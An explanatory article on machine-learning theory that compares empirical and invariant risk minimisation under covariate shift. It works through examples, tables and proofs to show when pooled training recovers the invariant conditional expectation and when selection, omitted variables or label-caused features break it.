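# When ordinary training is enough under covariate shift: empirical and invariant risk minimisation compared

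## Environments, covariate shift and two ways to train

Empirical risk minimisation (ERM) and invariant risk minimisation (IRM) are two ways of training a predictive model on labelled examples from several sources, such as hospitals, countries or cameras. ERM is ordinary training, which pools all the examples and chooses the model with the lowest average error on them. IRM, which dates from 2019, keeps the sources separate and looks for features of the input whose relation to the label is the same in every source. The choice between them matters most when the model will be used somewhere that supplied no training data, and it depends on how the sources differ. Under covariate shift, only the mix of inputs differs, and a given input goes with the same labels in every source. The two methods then have the same target.

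### One task at many sites

Biologists monitor wild animals with camera traps, which are stationary cameras triggered by heat or movement. In *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) assembled 57,868 images from 20 camera-trap sites in the American Southwest and trained a neural network on pictures from ten of them. With empty frames excluded, the network misidentified the animal in 19% of new pictures from those ten sites and 41% of pictures from nine sites not used in training. All the sites were in one region with the same species, and the overall mix of species was similar in both groups, so Beery and colleagues doubted that a change in the animals explained the gap. Cropping each picture to the animal reduced the error rates to 8% and 20%, but the rate was still more than twice as high at the new sites. Researchers still use these pictures to study shifts between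 places. *WildIng* (2026), for example, pairs them with a set from the Serengeti.

Each site is an *environment*, a source of data with its own joint distribution of inputs $X$ and labels $Y$. Here $X$ is a picture, and $Y$ is simplified to 1 if the picture shows a coyote and 0 if it does not. A superscript $e$ marks the environment. $\mathcal{E}_{tr}$ is the set of environments that supply training data, and $\mathcal{E}_{all}$ is the larger set in which the model has to work, including unseen sites.

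The *support* of an environment is the set of inputs that can occur there. Stationary cameras at two sites have different backgrounds, so the supports of the two sites barely overlap in raw pixels. It is easier to describe each picture by the animal's shape and the kind of background, and to ask which combinations can occur at each site.

The *conditional expectation* is the average label among cases with the same input:

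$$m^e(x) = \mathbb{E}[Y^e \mid X^e = x].$$

For a yes/no label, $m^e(x)$ is the probability of "yes". If 70 out of 100 indistinguishable pictures taken at dusk show coyotes, $m^e(x)$ is 0.7 for each of them, and no predictor that uses only the picture can do better than predicting 0.7.

The *risk* of a predictor $f$ in environment $e$ is its expected loss there:

$$R^e(f) = \mathbb{E}[\ell(f(X^e), Y^e)].$$

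The loss $\ell$ measures how far a prediction is from the label. It will usually be the squared error or the cross-entropy, which is very large when a prediction is confident but wrong.

A model that must work at sites nobody has visited yet needs a standard that covers them all. The usual one is the worst case:

$$\min_{f} \; \max_{e \in \mathcal{E}_{all}} R^e(f).$$

This objective scores each predictor by the environment where it does worst, then selects the predictor with the best score, which we call the *ideal predictor*. In the doctoral thesis *Out of Distribution Generalization in Machine Learning*, Arjovsky (2019) accepts that an average over environments would make perfect sense if one knew how likely each deployment environment was, but doubts that people can often write that knowledge down as a probability distribution. Arjovsky admits that the maximum has a drawback too. If one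 camera has a fogged lens, its risk may exceed all the others, and two predictors that tie on the foggy pictures get the same score even if one of them is much worse on clear ones.

The training data are not enough to compute this maximum, because they include no examples from most environments in $\mathcal{E}_{all}$. Every practical method therefore minimises a different quantity and relies on an assumption about how the unseen environments resemble the seen ones.

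### Covariate shift

Covariate shift is one such assumption. "Covariate" is the statistician's word for an input to a regression. The distribution of inputs may change from one environment to another, but the distribution of the label given the input may not:

$$P^e(Y \mid X = x) = P(Y \mid X = x) \quad \text{for every } e \in \mathcal{E}_{all}.$$

The term "covariate shift" comes from Shimodaira (2000), in *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function*. The paper covers cases such as sample surveys, where the covariates are distributed differently in the sample than in the whole population. Kyoto University's *LSIC HOME PAGE*, which offers software for the paper, defines the term only by the change in the covariates. Kimura and Hino (2024), in *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning*, explicitly state the other half of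 the definition, that the label's distribution given the input stays the same. Shimodaira considered two distributions, one for the sample and one for the population. With many environments, the label's distribution given the input must be the same in all of them, including those without data.

An *invariant conditional expectation* is a weaker condition than strict covariate shift, and it is often enough. It requires only that $m^e(x)$ be the same function in every environment, so we can write it as $m(x)$. The two conditions are equivalent for a yes/no label, because the probability of "yes" fixes the whole distribution, but they can differ for a numerical label. Suppose the label is the animal's weight, which staff estimate from the picture, and the staff at one site are careless but not biased. Their estimates scatter more widely around the same average, so the conditional expectation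 is invariant but strict covariate shift fails.

In *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?*, Ahuja, Wang and colleagues (2020) analyse covariate shift under the weaker condition and assume that every environment has the same support. For their worst-case result, they also assume that the scatter around the average is the same everywhere.

The camera traps show how easily either condition can fail. If annotators judge each picture on its own, by the same rules at every site, the label depends on nothing that varies except the picture. But Beery and colleagues report that biologists who cannot make out a frame often label it using a clearer one from the same burst. The blurred frame's label then depends on something outside $X$. Among blurred frames that look alike, the share showing coyotes could change with the number of coyotes in the area.

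### Empirical risk minimisation

ERM ignores which environment an example came from. With $n$ training examples in all, it solves

$$\min_{f} \; \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(f(x_i), y_i).$$

Empirical risk minimisation chooses the available model with the lowest average loss on the pooled data. As the data grow, a model's average loss approaches its risk in the training mixture, $R(f) = \sum_{e} \pi^e R^e(f)$, where $\pi^e$ is the share of examples that come from environment $e$.

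The average training loss is an unbiased estimate of the risk for data like the training data. Kimura and Hino point out that under covariate shift it is no longer an unbiased estimate of the risk in deployment. For example, an average over ten camera sites estimates the error at those ten sites. Importance weighting corrects the estimate by multiplying each example's loss by how much more common its input is in deployment than in training. The case for ordinary training depends on a separate question, which is whether a biased estimate of the risk also leads to the wrong predictor.

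Pooling discards information. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of MNIST, a popular set of handwritten digits. The digits came from different writers under different conditions, and the makers of MNIST shuffled them so that the training and test sets would have similar mixes of writers. Nobody can tell from the shuffled data which regularities hold for every writer and which hold for only a few.

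### Invariant risk minimisation

Arjovsky and colleagues motivate their alternative with a thought experiment. Someone trains a network to tell cows from camels, using pictures in which most of the cows stand on green pasture and most of the camels in desert. The network learns to classify green landscapes as cows and beige ones as camels, so it fails on cows at the beach. Beery and colleagues published a commercial recogniser's output on three photographs of cows. The recogniser gave "cow" 99% confidence for the one in a pasture, but "cow" was not among its top five labels for the two taken by the sea. Later papers, including that of Ahuja and colleagues, wrongly describe the thought experiment as an experiment that Beery's group ran.

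The remedy uses the fact that the link between cows and grass is strong but varies between environments. In the thought experiment, 80% of cows stand on grass in one training environment and 90% in another. Suppose also that half the animals are cows, that camels stand on sand as often as cows stand on grass, and that the model will be used where these patterns are nearly reversed, with most cows on sand and most camels on grass. Let the label be 1 for a cow.

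| Environment | Cows on grass | Error of the rule "green means cow" | Average label of green pictures | Average label of cow-shaped pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training 1 | 80% | 20% | 0.8 | 1 |
| Training 2 | 90% | 10% | 0.9 | 1 |
| Deployment | 10% | 90% | 0.1 | 1 |

The average label of green pictures is 0.8 in one training environment and 0.9 in the other, while the average label of cow-shaped pictures is the same in both. This is a sign, visible before deployment, that background is a *spurious feature*, which is a part of the input whose association with the label changes between environments.

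IRM turns this comparison into a training rule. It splits the predictor into a representation $\Phi$, which extracts features from the input, and a final step $w$, which turns the features into a prediction:

$$\min_{\Phi,\, w} \sum_{e \in \mathcal{E}_{tr}} R^e(w \circ \Phi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad w \in \arg\min_{\bar{w}} R^e(\bar{w} \circ \Phi) \;\; \text{for all } e \in \mathcal{E}_{tr}.$$

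Invariant risk minimisation seeks the most predictive features for which the same final step is optimal in every training environment. For squared error and cross-entropy, the best final step is the conditional expectation of the label given the features, so the constraint requires this expectation to be the same in every training environment wherever the supports of the features overlap. In the table, shape meets this constraint and background does not. A representation that ignores the picture also meets it, because half the animals are cows in every environment, but it predicts badly, so the objective rules it out.

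The problem has two levels. To check the constraint for a single $\Phi$, one must solve a separate minimisation in each environment, and a large network goes through a great many versions of $\Phi$ in training. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore propose a practical version, IRMv1:

$$\min_{\Phi} \sum_{e \in \mathcal{E}_{tr}} \Big( R^e(\Phi) + \lambda \, \big\| \nabla_{w \mid w = 1.0} \, R^e(w \cdot \Phi) \big\|^2 \Big).$$

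Now $\Phi$ is the whole predictor, and $w$ is a single number, fixed at 1, that multiplies its output. The second term, the *IRM penalty*, measures how fast the risk in each environment would change if $w$ moved away from 1. A slope of zero means that no rescaling of the predictions would lower the risk in that environment. The constant $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty, and $\lambda = 0$ gives ordinary training with each environment counting equally.

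In the cow example, the predictor that looks only at background gives the pooled averages, 0.85 for green and 0.15 for sand. Under squared error, its slope is about +0.035 in the first training environment, where the best multiplier would be 0.95, and about −0.035 in the second, where it would be 1.05. These slopes cancel on the pooled data, so rescaling the predictor would not reduce the error that ERM minimises. The IRM penalty squares the slopes before adding them, so they do not cancel. For the predictor that looks only at shape, both slopes are zero.

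The multiplier is fixed at 1 because training could otherwise shrink the penalty towards zero without changing any predictions, for example by multiplying the features by ten and dividing the final step by ten. Arjovsky and colleagues prove that for linear predictors a single fixed number is enough to express the condition. For nonlinear predictors, the penalty is a weaker check than the original constraint, because it tests only whether rescaling would help, and a predictor can be wrong in ways that rescaling can't fix. A predictor that always gives zero, for instance, has no penalty, so only the risk term counts against it. Ahuja and colleagues analyse a close variant that minimises the pooled risk while keeping the average penalty at or below $\epsilon$.

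### When is IRM better than ERM?

The cow story is a case of covariate shift, because the average label given the whole picture, shape and background together, is the same in all three rows of the table. A cow is labelled a cow whether it stands on grass or sand. Shape also predicts the label better than background does in both training environments. Arjovsky notes in the thesis that with unlimited data from even one environment with broad enough support, ordinary training would rely on shape. On this account, the network in the story goes wrong because it has too little data for its size.

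The worked example in the IRM paper falls outside covariate shift because the conditional expectation of the label given all the inputs changes between environments. One of the inputs is an effect of the label, and more data would not fix ERM's failure.

Results on real data did not settle which kind of problem is typical. In 2020 Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, who had co-written the IRM paper, reported that ERM still did as well as any other method on many tasks with unseen environments. This led Ahuja and colleagues to ask "when is IRM better than ERM (and vice versa)?" The question is still open, and research on it continues. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026) compares the two on text classifiers with several kinds of shortcut in the data. *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026), which describes a software library for testing robustness to changes of source, cites a case study on language inference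 in which IRM improved little on ERM.

Ahuja and colleagues compare how many examples each method needs to come within a given distance of the ideal predictor, if it gets there at all. They divide the problems by what stays invariant across environments. In some problems, the average label is stable only given part of the input, such as the animal's shape, and the rest of the input is misleading. In the others, the average label is stable given the whole input, and $m(x)$ is the target for both methods.

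## Why ordinary training finds the ideal predictor

If the average label for each input is the same in every environment, the same function, $m(x)$, has the lowest possible risk in all of them. Ordinary training minimises an average of those risks, so it finds $m(x)$ if it has enough data and a flexible enough model.

### Splitting the risk

Take one environment $e$, any predictor $f$, and squared error. Adding and subtracting $m^e(X^e)$ inside the square, and then expanding, gives

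$$R^e(f) = \mathbb{E}\big[(Y^e - m^e(X^e))^2\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[(m^e(X^e) - f(X^e))^2\big] + 2\,\mathbb{E}\big[(Y^e - m^e(X^e))(m^e(X^e) - f(X^e))\big].$$

The cross term, at the end, is zero. To see why, look only at the cases with one particular input $x$. Among them $m^e(x) - f(x)$ is a constant, so it can move outside the average. That leaves the average of $Y^e - m^e(x)$ among cases with input $x$, which is zero because $m^e(x)$ is the average label of exactly those cases. The cross term is therefore zero at every input, and so it is zero overall. The risk becomes

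$$R^e(f) = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}(Y^e \mid X^e)\big]}_{\text{noise}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[(f(X^e) - m^e(X^e))^2\big]}_{\text{excess risk}}.$$

The noise is the variation in labels among cases with the same input. It doesn't depend on $f$, so no choice of predictor can reduce it. The *excess risk* of a predictor is its risk minus the lowest risk attainable in some comparison class, here all functions of the input. Under squared error, it equals the mean squared distance between $f$ and $m^e$. It is zero when $f = m^e$ and positive when $f$ differs from $m^e$ on a set of inputs with positive probability.

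### From one environment to all of them

Everything up to this point holds in any single environment, with no assumption about the others. Now suppose that $m^e$ is the same function $m$ in every environment in $\mathcal{E}_{all}$. Choosing $f = m$ makes the excess risk zero in all of them together, so

$$R^e(m) \le R^e(f) \quad \text{for every predictor } f \text{ and every } e \in \mathcal{E}_{all}.$$

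Because $m$ does at least as well as any predictor $f$ in each environment, its weighted average risk is also no higher than that of $f$, whatever the weights. So $m$ minimises the risk in the training mixture, $\sum_e \pi^e R^e(f)$, whether one hospital supplies half of the records or 95% of them. The highest risk of $m$ across the environments is also no higher than that of $f$, which makes $m$ the ideal predictor.

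With a shared $m$, a biased estimate of the risk does not lead to the wrong predictor, because the same function minimises the risk in both training and deployment.

To deal with cases like the fogged lens, Arjovsky suggests looking for a predictor that minimises the worst-case error and is also Pareto-optimal, meaning that no other predictor does better in one environment without doing worse in another. When the environments share the same $m$, $m$ meets both conditions, because no predictor does better than it on either the foggy pictures or the clear ones.

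Invariant risk minimisation has the same target for the same reason. Because $m$ minimises each environment's risk among all functions, no rescaling of its output can lower any of those risks, so every slope in the IRM penalty is zero and $m$ satisfies the IRM constraint. It also has the lowest pooled risk of any predictor. Ahuja and colleagues prove that $m$ is the only solution to both the ERM and IRM problems if the model class contains it and all environments have the same support.

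Another well-known argument for ordinary training assumes that the training and deployment environments are all random draws from one distribution over environments. With enough of them, no method beats ERM on average unless it assumes something more about the data. Arjovsky finds this assumption too strong, because few people can say that their deployment sites are random draws, and also too weak, because it ignores what most people know about how their sites are related. A shared $m$ is an example of such knowledge. It gives a guarantee for the worst case rather than the average, however the environments were chosen, but it requires an assumption about the labels in environments that have supplied no data.

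### What pooling computes

Suppose nobody knows whether the environments agree. With unlimited data and a flexible model, ERM approaches the average label among all pooled cases with input $x$. Let $p^e(x)$ be the probability of input $x$ in environment $e$, or its density if the inputs are continuous. Environment $e$ supplies a share $\pi^e p^e(x)$ of the pooled cases at $x$, so

$$m_{\text{pool}}(x) = \sum_{e} w^e(x)\, m^e(x), \qquad w^e(x) = \frac{\pi^e p^e(x)}{\sum_{e'} \pi^{e'} p^{e'}(x)}.$$

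The pooled conditional expectation is an average of the environments' conditional expectations $m^e(x)$, weighted by how much data each environment supplies at that input. *Mixture Domain Adaptation to Improve Semantic Segmentation in Real-World Surveillance* (2022) derives the same formula for a deployment site that is a mixture of known sources, and traces it to a rule that Mansour and colleagues proposed for combining predictors. Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Invariance Modeling of Multi-Environment Data*, use the version with equal shares. They prove that the pooled distribution of the label matches every environment's own if and only if those distributions are identical. The same holds for conditional expectations. The weights add up to 1, so if every $m^e(x)$ is the same number, the pooled expectation is that number too.

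A small example shows both cases. Let $X$ be 0 or 1, with $m(0) = 0.2$ and $m(1) = 0.8$ in both environments. In environment A, 90% of cases have $X = 1$, compared with 30% in environment B. Each environment supplies 1,000 cases, and for simplicity the counts match the probabilities exactly.

| | A | B | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases with $X=1$ | 900 | 300 | 1,200 |
| "Yes" among them | 720 (0.8) | 240 (0.8) | 960 (0.8) |
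| Cases with $X=0$ | 100 | 700 | 800 |
| "Yes" among them | 20 (0.2) | 140 (0.2) | 160 (0.2) |
| "Yes" among all cases | 740 (0.74) | 380 (0.38) | 1,120 (0.56) |

Pooling the data gives 0.8 and 0.2, which are correct in both environments. The overall rate of "yes" is almost twice as high in A as in B only because the two environments have different mixes of inputs. A large gap in base rates is therefore not evidence against a shared $m(x)$.

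Now change one number. In B only, let $m(1)$ be 0.4, so that 120 of the 300 cases with $X = 1$ are "yes". Pooling gives

$$\frac{720 + 120}{1{,}200} = 0.75 \times 0.8 + 0.25 \times 0.4 = 0.70.$$

The pooled figure of 0.70 is too low for A and much too high for B, and more data of the same kind would only make it more precise. It also depends on how much of the data each supplied. If B had supplied four times as many cases as A, pooling would give 0.57, whereas in the original example it would still have given 0.8.

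The pooled predictor is no longer even the best compromise between A and B. Its squared-error risk is 0.169 in A and 0.211 in B, whereas predicting 0.6 at $X = 1$ would give 0.196 in both, the lowest worst-case risk possible for this pair. Robust optimisation, which directly minimises the largest training risk, would find this value. Arjovsky and colleagues show that, under some technical conditions, robust optimisation amounts to minimising a weighted average of the training risks, with weights that depend on the problem. Here it is the same as pooling with three quarters of the weight on B. Robust optimisation therefore doesn't solve the problem when the environments disagree, since 0.6 is also wrong in both and comes with no guarantee for a third environment. When they agree, all the weighted averages have the same minimiser, so robust optimisation gives the same predictor as pooling.

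By the formula, the conditional expectation in the cow and camel problem, given body shape and background colour, depends on the background only if shape leaves some doubt about the animal. Gu, Fang and colleagues (2024) argue in *Causality Pursuit from Heterogeneous Environments via Neural Adversarial Invariance Learning* that it would depend heavily on the background, so a model that learned it perfectly would still be unreliable in a zoo. Their argument does not apply to the earlier cow example, where shape alone identified the animal.

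Suppose the shape in that example is misleading in 10% of pictures of either animal, independently of the background, while the proportions of animals and backgrounds stay the same. A cow-shaped animal on sand is then a cow with probability 0.69 where 80% of cows stand on grass, 0.50 where 90% do, and 0.99 where only 10% do. The conditional expectation given both inputs therefore changes between environments, and ordinary training on the first two would estimate a probability between 0.50 and 0.69. Whether the conditional expectation stays the same across environments in this example depends on how well the inputs identify the animal.

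### Proposition 1 of Ahuja and colleagues

The best-known formal statement of this kind is more general than covariate shift needs. Proposition 1 of Ahuja and colleagues allows for problems in which only part of the input has a stable relation to the label. It makes two assumptions:

1. There is a representation $\Phi^*$ of the input for which the average label given $\Phi^*(X)$ is the same in every environment in $\mathcal{E}_{all}$. The variance of the label given $\Phi^*(X)$ is a constant, $\xi^2$, at every value of the representation and in every environment.
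2. In at least one environment in $\mathcal{E}_{all}$, the representation contains all the information that the input has about the label.

Let $m(z)$ be the average label given $\Phi^*(X) = z$. By the proposition, the predictor $m(\Phi^*(x))$ has the lowest worst-case risk over $\mathcal{E}_{all}$ under squared error.

The proof uses the same split of the risk. The predictor $m(\Phi^*(x))$ has risk $\xi^2$ in every environment, because only the noise remains. In the environment from assumption 2, the average label given the whole input is also $m(\Phi^*(x))$, so no predictor can have risk below $\xi^2$ there. Every predictor therefore has a worst-case risk of at least $\xi^2$, and $m(\Phi^*(x))$ achieves it.

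This argument is weaker than the one for covariate shift because it doesn't show that $m(\Phi^*(x))$ is the best predictor in each environment, and often it isn't. If shape is ambiguous, a predictor that also uses the background will beat a shape-only predictor wherever the background is informative. The proof works only because constant variance guarantees that $q$, where the background is useless, is at least as noisy as any other environment.

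Without this assumption, the conclusion can fail. Suppose there are two environments, and the average label is 0 in both whatever the animal's shape, so the shape-only predictor always predicts 0. In $q$, the label has variance 1, and a background score with mean 0 and variance 1 is unrelated to it. In the other environment, the label has variance 4 and the background score equals the label. The shape-only predictor has risks of 1 and 4, while a predictor that outputs half the background score has risks of 1.25 and 1. Using the background lowers the worst-case risk from 4 to 1.25, so the ideal predictor uses it even though the average label given the shape is the same in both environments.

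Under covariate shift, $m(x)$ is invariant on the full input, so $\Phi^*$ is the input itself. Assumption 2 then holds automatically, and the variance doesn't have to be constant, because $m$ already has the lowest risk in each environment. One environment can be ten times noisier than another without changing which function is best in either. Ahuja and colleagues use this argument to prove that ordinary training finds $m$, and their proof doesn't use the variance.

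The variance condition is unnecessary, and it would be too restrictive for yes/no labels. Such a label has variance $m(x)(1 - m(x))$, so if the variance were constant, $m(x)$ could take at most two values, such as 0.2 and 0.8. The example with A and B happens to meet the condition, but a real problem with a range of easy and hard cases would not. Gu and colleagues also require only the average to be invariant in their own model, arguing that this is more realistic and lets the noise differ between environments.

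### Which losses the guarantee covers

Minimising squared error gives the conditional expectation because the mean of a set of labels is the number with the smallest average squared distance from them. Other losses can give a different predictor, and what has to stay invariant depends on the loss.

Cross-entropy for a yes/no label has the same target as squared error. If $f(x)$ is the predicted probability of "yes", Ahuja and colleagues show that

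$$R^e(f) = \mathbb{E}\big[H(m^e(X^e))\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(m^e(X^e)\,\|\,f(X^e)\big)\big].$$

$H$ is the entropy of the label given the input. It measures the label's uncertainty and replaces the variance. $\mathrm{KL}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero if the predicted and true probabilities agree and positive if they don't. The rest of the argument is unchanged. In the example, training with cross-entropy would also return 0.8 and 0.2, and the same misleading 0.70 after the change in B.

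For the general case with a representation, Ahuja and colleagues replace the assumption of constant variance with the assumption that no environment has a higher average entropy than $q$. This is closer to what the proof requires. Under squared error, the corresponding condition on average variance would also be enough. Neither condition is necessary when $m(x)$ is invariant on the full input.

Absolute loss, $|f(x) - y|$, is minimised by the median instead of the average, so an invariant average is no longer enough. In the example of staff who estimate animals' weights from pictures, suppose that for one kind of picture the staff at site A always write 10 kg, while those at site B write 8 kg for 80% of the pictures and 18 kg for the rest. The average is 10 kg at both sites, so training with squared error gives 10, the best prediction for that loss at both. The median is 10 at A but 8 at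 B. Training with absolute loss on equal amounts of data from each site also gives 10, with an expected loss of 0 at A and 3.2 at B. Predicting 8 would give an expected loss of 2 at both sites, so ordinary training misses the ideal predictor under absolute loss.

| Loss | Best prediction at $x$ | What must be the same in every environment |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error | Average label | $m(x)$ |
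| Cross-entropy, yes/no label | Probability of "yes" | $m(x)$ |
| Cross-entropy, several classes | Probability of each class | All the class probabilities |
| Absolute loss | Median label | The median given $x$ |
| Share of wrong answers | Most common label | The most common label given $x$ |

The last row is easier to satisfy than the others. If $m(1)$ in B had dropped to 0.6 rather than 0.4, pooling would have given 0.75. That is the wrong probability for both environments, but "yes" would still have been the better guess in both. Changes in $m(x)$ that don't cross one half therefore matter only to someone who acts on the probability itself.

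Strict covariate shift covers every row. The best prediction at $x$ depends only on the distribution of labels at $x$, so if that whole distribution is the same in every environment, so is the best prediction, whatever the loss. Ahuja and colleagues mention an earlier result by Koyama and Yamaguchi for the representation case, which applies to more losses because it makes the stronger assumption that the conditional probabilities are invariant.

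### The conditions that remain

A shared $m(x)$ ensures that ordinary training has the right target, but not that it gets there. A real model will be some $f$ that is close to $m$ in places and further away in others. Its excess risk in deployment is the mean squared distance from $m$ over the deployment inputs, while training controls that distance only over the training inputs. Suppose a model in the example predicts 0.3 instead of 0.2 at $X = 0$, and is otherwise correct. This mistake adds 0.001 to the risk in A, where $X = 0$ is rare, and 0.007 in B. Apart from the invariance of $m(x)$ itself, which is the first thing to check, there are four conditions:

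- The training data must cover the inputs that occur in deployment. If $X = 1$ never occurs in training, every possible value of $f(1)$ has the same training risk.
- The model class must contain $m(x)$ or something close to it. A model that has to give the same answer for both values of $X$ would settle on 0.56 in the example, and that number depends on how much data A and B supply.
- There must be enough data for the average training loss to rank the models correctly.
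- The training algorithm must find a model whose average loss is close to the lowest in the class.

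## Checking whether the conditional expectation is the same in every environment

We cannot measure $m^e(x)$ in an environment without labels, so the argument that all environments share the same $m(x)$ has to start from knowledge of how the data arose. Labelled data from several environments can then support or contradict that argument.

Whether the conditional expectation is the same in every environment depends on what $X$ leaves out. Cases with the same input still differ in other ways, and the average label at $x$ averages over those differences. This average can change between environments if the omitted factors are more common in one than in another, or if they affect the label differently.

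### How the labels arise

The condition is easiest to defend when the inputs cause the label. A wheat field's yield depends on rain, soil and fertiliser. A dry region has a different mix of fields, but a field with the same rain, soil and fertiliser should yield as much there, on average, as anywhere else. Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, start from a general version of this idea. If $X$ consists of all the direct causes of the label, the label's distribution given $X$ stays the same whatever happens to the inputs, unless something also acts on the label directly, such as a region planting a hardier variety of wheat.

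It can be hard to argue that the environment does not affect the label directly. Heinze-Deml, Peters and Meinshausen (2017), in *Invariant Causal Prediction for Nonlinear Models*, predict countries' fertility rates from nine variables, including infant mortality and GDP per capita, and treat the continents as environments. They have to assume that a country's continent affects its fertility rate only through those nine variables. They call their choices debatable and say they might also have wanted variables for the spread of new ideas, which are harder to measure.

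Human annotation is the other favourable case, as long as the annotators judge each input on its own and by the same rules in every environment. If several people vote on whether a picture shows a cow, $m(x)$ is the probability that the vote on picture $x$ is "yes". Arjovsky calls such problems "realizable", which in learning theory usually means that the model class contains a perfect predictor. Ahuja and colleagues add that the groups of annotators must not differ much between environments. They suspect that many of the image collections on which ERM did about as well as other methods were labelled in this way.

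The argument fails if annotators use anything besides the input, as the biologists did with blurred camera-trap frames. It also doesn't apply when one part of the data serves as the label for another, as when a language model learns to predict a missing word from the words around it. Arjovsky warns that in such problems the conditional expectation can easily change whenever the distribution of inputs does.

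Whether $m(x)$ is the same in every environment can depend on what the label records. *The Causal Structure of Domain Invariant Supervised Representation Learning* (Wang and Veitch, 2022) discusses a system for 11 clinics in Thailand that checks photographs of the retina for damage from diabetes. If the label is a specialist's reading of the photograph, poor lighting or a worn camera changes only the mix of inputs, and $m(x)$ stays the same. If the label is the patient's true condition, as Wang and Veitch assume, the disease is a cause of the photograph, and $m(x)$ depends on how common the disease is.

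Suppose a dark spot appears in 80% of photographs of diseased eyes and 10% of photographs of healthy ones, at every clinic. If 10% of a clinic's patients have the disease, 47% of the patients with a spot have it. If 30% have the disease, the figure is 77%. In the earlier example with environments A and B, a difference in base rates was harmless because it came from the mix of inputs. Here the base rate itself differs, so the probability of disease given a spot also differs between clinics.

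A feature caused by the label does more damage if its link to the label also varies between environments. Wang and Veitch suggest that staff may leave the room light on more often for patients with poor eyesight, so that brightness helps predict the disease, and that this habit may differ between clinics. "Invariant Risk Minimization" builds such a problem from handwritten digits. Digits of 5 or more get the label 1 and the others 0, and a quarter of the labels are then flipped at random. Each digit is coloured red for label 0 or green for label 1, but the colour matches the final label in only 90%, 80% or 10% of cases, depending on the environment. Ahuja and colleagues calculate that the average label of a red digit of 5 or more is 0.25, 0.43 and 0.96 in the three environments.

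An unrecorded cause of the label can have a similar effect. Wang and Veitch give the example of predicting from a review's text whether readers will find it helpful. Upbeat people are more likely to call a review helpful, and book reviews may attract more of them than reviews of electronics do. If $H$ stands for whatever nobody recorded, the average of a yes/no label is

$$m^e(x) = \sum_h P(Y = 1 \mid x, h)\, P^e(h \mid x).$$

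Even if the first factor is the same in every environment, $m^e(x)$ can change if the second factor, the mix of $H$ among cases with the same input, varies. An unrecorded cause is harmless if this mix does not vary. Peters and colleagues therefore allow unrecorded causes that are unrelated to the recorded ones and have the same distribution in every environment.

### Which variables the input contains

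Whether the conditional expectation is the same in every environment depends on the label and the inputs, so leaving out one variable can make it differ. Suppose that at each of two hospitals, a disease affects 20% of younger patients with an abnormal blood test and 60% of older patients with one. Among patients with an abnormal test, a quarter are older at the first hospital and three quarters at the second. With the test result and age group as inputs, the conditional expectation for these patients is the same at both hospitals. If someone removes age to protect privacy, the average label for an abnormal test becomes 0.3 at the first hospital and 0.5 at the second.

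Peters and colleagues show the same thing with data from experiments that disabled genes. The activity of the gene YMR321C varied clearly more in these experiments than in undisturbed cells. After they accounted for the activity of a second gene, YPL273W, the remaining difference was not statistically significant. They also warn that including only some of the direct causes, or replacing a direct cause with an indirect one, may not be enough.

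Adding a variable can also break the condition if the variable is an effect of the label, like the red and green ink. Using every available input is therefore no safer than using only a few.

The condition also holds trivially if $X$ includes the hospital's name, or a watermark that identifies the hospital. No input then occurs at two hospitals, so the conditional expectation cannot differ between them. But every input from a new hospital will be absent from the training data.

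### How selection changes the average label

Even with careful labelling, the conditional expectation can differ between environments if the label affects which cases enter the data. Of the 100 indistinguishable dusk pictures, 70 show coyotes. One site keeps all 70 but, to save space, only half of the other 30, so the average label of these pictures in its archive is 70/85, or 0.82. Another site deletes half of its dusk pictures without looking at them, and its average stays at about 0.7.

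In general, let $s^e(x, y)$ be the probability that environment $e$ keeps a case with input $x$ and label $y$. If the average label was $m(x)$ before selection, then among the cases that remain it is

$$m^e(x) = \frac{m(x)\, s^e(x, 1)}{m(x)\, s^e(x, 1) + (1 - m(x))\, s^e(x, 0)}.$$

If selection depends only on the input, $s^e$ cancels and $m(x)$ is unchanged. If selection also depends on the label, it multiplies the odds of "yes" by $s^e(x,1)/s^e(x,0)$, which changes $m(x)$ unless $m(x)$ is 0 or 1.

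Ahuja and colleagues use selection to build a version of the coloured digits that is meant to satisfy covariate shift. High digits again have the label 1 and low ones 0, but no labels are flipped. Each digit is coloured red or green at random. It then stays in the data with probability $1 - \psi$ if its colour matches its label (green for 1, red for 0), and with probability $\psi$ otherwise. The two training environments have $\psi = 0.1$ and $\psi = 0.2$, and the test environment has $\psi = 0.9$. Among the remaining digits labelled 1, 90%, 80% and 10% are green, respectively, so a model that relies on colour would do well in training and badly in the test.

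Whether $m(x)$ is the same in all three environments depends on how certain the labels are. Let $p$ be the probability, before selection, that a particular digit has the label 1, and suppose that it is red. Half of all digits are red whatever their label. The probability that this digit is red, has the label 1 and stays in the data is therefore $\tfrac{1}{2}p\psi$. The probability that it is red, has the label 0 and stays is $\tfrac{1}{2}(1-p)(1-\psi)$, because for that label red is the matching colour. Dividing the first by the sum of the two gives

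$$P(Y = 1 \mid x) = \frac{p\,\psi}{p\,\psi + (1-p)(1-\psi)}.$$

| Probability of label 1 before selection | $\psi = 0.1$ | $\psi = 0.2$ | $\psi = 0.9$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $p = 1$ | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| $p = 0.99$ | 0.917 | 0.961 | 0.999 |
| $p = 0.9$ | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.99 |

With $p = 1$, the conditional expectation is the same in every environment, even though the link between colour and label reverses. With $p = 0.9$, the expectation ranges from 0.50 to 0.99, as it did for the cow-shaped animal on sand when shape was misleading in 10% of pictures.

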